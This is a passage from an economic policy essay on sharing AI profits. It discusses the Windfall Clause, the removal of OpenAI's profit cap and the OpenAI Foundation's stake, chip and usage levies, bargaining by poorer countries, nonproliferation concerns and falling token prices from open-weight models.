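OpenAI would owe nothing under this schedule today. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so its profit would be well below the first threshold even if it had no costs. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned about $300 billion before tax in 2022, one of the largest profits any company has ever made, and would have owed about $2 billion.

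While a windfall looks unlikely, signing the clause costs a company little compared with what it might later owe, and the legal case for signing depends on that. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts judge a donation by what was reasonable when the directors agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Allowing for the delay and the low odds, they put the cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015.

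The answer depends heavily on the 1% chance. At 10%, the same promise would cost about $6.5 billion, and directors would find it harder to justify. The frontier labs' prospects are much better than in 2019, so the clause, which nobody has signed, has probably become harder to sign each year. Vaccine makers accepted their influenza commitments while a pandemic was still hypothetical.

The bands also apply to each company separately. If ten companies each earned 0.5% of world output, they would owe less than 1% of their combined profit. One company earning the same total would owe twenty times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms could use loopholes or accounting to avoid paying, but think careful drafting and monitoring would prevent some of this.

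*The Windfall Clause* answers the objection that governments should simply tax the windfall. It accepts that taxation might be better overall, but argues that a clause needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and that its money can go to other countries. The second point matters more for poor countries, since tax revenue mostly stays where a government collects it. *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects to waiting for a windfall and then dividing it, and would spread the opportunity to benefit from AI beforehand.

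Another critique, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would take profits from a broad group of investors and hand them to the company's chief executive, who would then have more reason to win the race to build advanced AI. The objection is strong if the company chooses where the money goes. O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that the company pay a separate distributor, which would be the other party to the contract and could sue for the money. But the two parties could also agree to change the contract, and OpenAI's history shows how easily that can happen when they are closely connected.

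### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. Under the rules OpenAI (2019) announced, its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that investment. The company expected to set lower caps for later investors, and it reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

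OpenAI reportedly loosened its profit cap before removing it. *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a post citing 2023 press reports, describes a change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100x cap would reach about 620x after ten years. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when the post appeared.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also said that serving everyone would require hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that ordinary shares would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies.

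A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) suggested that investors had the most to celebrate. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen instead complained to Axios, in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), that OpenAI's nonprofit had already failed to hold the company to its mission, so leaving it in charge would change little.

Altman's argument about competition is weaker than his argument about capital. If many companies compete, none of them may earn enough to reach a cap, in which case keeping it would cost investors nothing. Investors who want a cap removed probably think their returns could exceed it. The need for capital was real, though, because a lab that promises to limit returns has to compete for money with labs that don't.

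The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether the public gained from the swap depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The table assumes the old caps would have allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total, though OpenAI has not published the real figure. It leaves out the extra shares and any dilution of the 26%.

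| Total eventual returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the Foundation does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse in the extreme case the company designed the cap for. The extra shares would close some of that gap.

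The OpenAI Foundation now has substantial assets to give away. Its stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets, but it had started the year with only $14 million and received its new shares in October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. In less than a year, it has probably paid out about as much as Kyoto's levy on carbon credits ever raised.

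The Foundation does not have to spend any of this abroad. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks, which could help people everywhere. But the $50 million People-First AI Fund took applications only from American charities.

The two sides of the swap were not at arm's length either. OpenAI says that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes before the swap went ahead, but recipients abroad had no representative. The Foundation still has the power to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of shares would preserve that control even if the Foundation sold its whole 26% stake.

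Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI industry whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold.

### Proposals for governments

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper, combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Including the third aim is sensible because a government that fears misuse will refuse the other two. The aims can also conflict, since the skills a country needs to adapt a model may let it remove the model's safeguards.

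*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes an explicit exchange in which the United States would offer money, monitored access to its best models or security guarantees, and other governments would agree to follow safety rules and keep dangerous systems from spreading. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, because sharing power changes the balance between giver and recipient. Cheap access to a medical model would probably persuade a small country to sign, but the United States might have to offer China some control over its own most advanced systems to persuade it to stop building them.

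Such a promise has to remain believable after the other side has done its part. The essay suggests small, reversible steps, outside inspectors, and valuable assets held in escrow, which a country would lose if it broke the deal. It accepts that these tools could fail if AI made one country strong enough to break any agreement with little harm to itself. Chad was in a similar position once its pipeline was built, although the World Bank lost far less than a government that had given up its AI programme would lose.

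The UN's plans are smaller and depend on donations. In February 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help developing countries get skills, data and affordable computing power. Split equally among 150 countries, that would be a one-time payment of $20 million each. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes several such funds, run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7 group of rich democracies, recommends targeted investment, knowledge transfer and partnerships with labs.

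These ideas could start quickly because nobody has to amend a law or sign a treaty. Like the Adaptation Fund, they would depend on donors' goodwill.

### Profit, usage or computing power

A regime that didn't depend on donations would need a trigger, and AI offers at least three.

| Trigger | Who would report it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | The lab | Shift profits abroad, reinvest them or split up |
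| Usage | The lab, or the country where the users live | Move users to models they run themselves |
| Computing power | Chipmakers and cloud providers | Buy chips from a country that doesn't charge |

Profit is the fairest trigger for payments, because a company pays only when it has gained, but it is also the easiest to delay. A lab can spend everything it earns on new data centres for a decade and owe nothing, even as other companies lay off workers because of its products.

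A country can tax AI usage without cooperation from the lab's home government. France and Britain already tax some of the revenue that large technology companies earn from their residents, and a similar tax could cover AI subscriptions. But the money would go mostly to countries with rich users. A 3% tax on $10 million of AI sales in Malawi would raise $300,000. The US government also objects to such taxes, and Canada dropped one in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

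A charge on computing power comes closest to the Kyoto registry and the French ticket levy, because it applies to something large and countable that buyers badly want. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If AI chip sales were $400 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $4 billion a year, about what the Montreal Protocol's fund collected in its first 30 years. Loss-making labs would pay too, but while chips are scarce, most of the cost would probably fall on chipmakers, who already charge what buyers will bear.

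AI companies are much easier to find than seed breeders or users of gene sequences, and a data centre is harder to hide than a vial of virus. But concentration helps whichever government has jurisdiction. The Dutch, Taiwanese and American governments could already collect a chip levy, while Zambia could not, and any of those three legislatures could later vote to redirect the money, as happened with the French levy. China could also expand its own chip production outside the scheme.

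The size of the public share matters as well as how a government collects it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how capable AI must become before it can finance broad transfers. In the model, raising the public share of AI profits from a low level to about a third can do as much as a large advance in the technology, while full nationalisation adds less. This suggests that a moderate levy could be worthwhile, but the results concern what a government can pay its own residents.

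### What countries without labs can withhold

Indonesia had virus samples and China had plans for CFC factories. Countries without frontier labs have several possible counterparts, of very different value.

Using access to customers as leverage is the most obvious feature that could carry over to AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to India, which was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and think it could demand both access to frontier models and the means to build its own. OpenAI has courted Indian users, introducing a subscription at 399 rupees a month (about $4.50) in August 2025 and offering new subscribers a free year from that November. A threat to close the market might therefore work for India. The same threat from Malawi would affect only its own users, such as nurses. A group of countries would have more weight, as developing countries did when they asked for standard contracts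 on virus samples, but each member could be tempted by a separate deal.

Data probably gives poorer countries little bargaining power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources as a precedent for trading something poorer countries have for a share of the benefits. But labs have already trained on much of the public internet, and nobody can easily trace one country's text in a finished model. Governments could more easily withhold new recordings of Chichewa speech or a national health database and charge for them, but they would earn modest sums because a lab can sell a good model without them.

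Minerals and energy give a few countries bargaining power. China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 helped it win concessions from the United States, including a pause in a rule that widened American export controls. The same year, the United Arab Emirates gained access to large numbers of American chips by offering energy, land and capital for data centres. Neither country is poor, and neither used its position to help poor countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is poor and mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt matters much more for batteries than for chips.

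Poorer countries' consent to safety rules is the closest match to what China and India offered under the Montreal Protocol, because rich countries would be paying for their own protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that AI misuse in poorer countries could threaten rich ones, just as lapses in biosafety can. But rich countries would have more reason to help states with enough computing power to cause harm than to help the poorest.

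### If the United States or China declines

A regime for sharing AI profits could not work without the United States, because the companies that earn most of them are based there. If the United States joined and China refused, the cost disadvantage for American labs could be small. A 2% charge on OpenAI's $50 billion of revenue would be $1 billion, far less than it spends on computing. The disadvantage would still be an effective argument in Congress against joining, and O'Keefe and colleagues say a windfall clause must keep its signatories competitive with firms that haven't signed.

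Other countries could follow the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members, and buy AI only from labs that pay into a sharing scheme. If the European Union, India, Japan and Brazil all did so, few labs could ignore them. But the Protocol's members gave up trade in chemicals they were already phasing out, while European hospitals and factories would be giving up some of the best AI systems. A threat to stop buying would be believable only if a lab that did pay offered a good enough alternative.

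Rivalry between the two countries may also produce sharing that no treaty requires, as each offers cheap models, chips or training to win customers and allies. A recipient with two suppliers can bargain and may get access faster than any UN fund could arrange it, but it would not get a share of the profits. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that developing countries would face growing pressure to choose a side, and the supplier could change the terms once schools and ministries depended on its systems.

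### Access and dangerous capabilities

Some forms of AI sharing could help someone build a weapon, which seabed royalties cannot do. Governments faced this problem with nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed spreading its civilian uses under international supervision, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened four years later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in exchange for help with civilian technology. India never joined. In the 1950s Canada had agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sent heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. It used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in May 1974, and called the explosion peaceful. The main exporting countries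 responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales.

Sharing AI is riskier than sharing a reactor in one respect. A reactor stays in place, but anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them in hours. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that spreading advanced capabilities to reckless groups could lead to artificial pandemics or major cyberattacks. It treats keeping the benefits of wide access without those risks as an unsolved problem.

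*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers two partial solutions for sharing a model across nations. Foreign users could pay for remote access while the weights stayed in the country that built the model, or a licensed operator in each partner country could hold a copy, with inspectors checking that nobody stole or altered it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that a government could offer models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease.

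Remote access lets the lab watch for misuse and cut off an offender, but a health ministry that built its clinics around an American model could also lose access in a dispute over tariffs. Licensing a copy of the model to a country is a better compromise, though only if the country has secure data centres. The risk of misuse does not justify refusing to share money.

Patent pools would do less for AI than their success with medicines suggests, because labs rely mainly on secret methods and expensive chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* cites that success and suggests pooling patents on important AI techniques, with safeguards. But a free patent licence would leave an AI developer in Ghana in much the same position as a vaccine maker that has Moderna's patents but not its know-how.

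### Open models and falling prices

All these schemes may be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap everywhere. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread around the world. The nearest equivalent in AI is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use the seat belt as an example of what an inventor's choice can do. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, and list the open release of models among several ways to meet it.

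Prices support the optimists' view. Labs charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. Early in 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that sending a million tokens a month to a leading American model and receiving a million back cost about $18, or 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. By the end of the year, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, charged about 70 cents for the same usage, less than 1% of average monthly income in either country.

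Heavier use can cancel the saving. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots. An Ethiopian programmer whose agent read 25 million tokens and wrote another 25 million in a month would pay DeepSeek $17.50. That is almost exactly the same share of income as ordinary use of the American model had cost.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries had used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, even as prices fell. Microsoft also found that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere, so free and cheap models do reach people whom American subscriptions miss. But for the two billion people who have no internet connection, electricity and mobile coverage would be a better form of benefit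 sharing than any AI model.

Open models also weaken the bargains described above. A government that can download a system a few months behind the best one has less reason to accept inspections in return for access to the best, just as companies with a gene sequence had less reason to sign WHO's contract. Open models also reduce the money available for sharing. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* finds that more competition may make AI markets fairer but can shrink the profits that would fund government transfers. If users keep most of the gains through low prices, a windfall clause will never pay out, which could be a good outcome.

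Access to AI tools would be a good outcome only for people who still have something to sell. If AI does nearly all valuable work, the Windfall Trust argues, poorer countries will need guaranteed access and a share of the wealth more than new tools. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could stop poor countries from growing by selling low-wage work, as they have in the past. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other office work for foreign clients. If AI took half of that business, the country would lose about $165 a year per person. A free chatbot might be worth that much to a student in Manila, but it would not replace a call-centre worker's salary.
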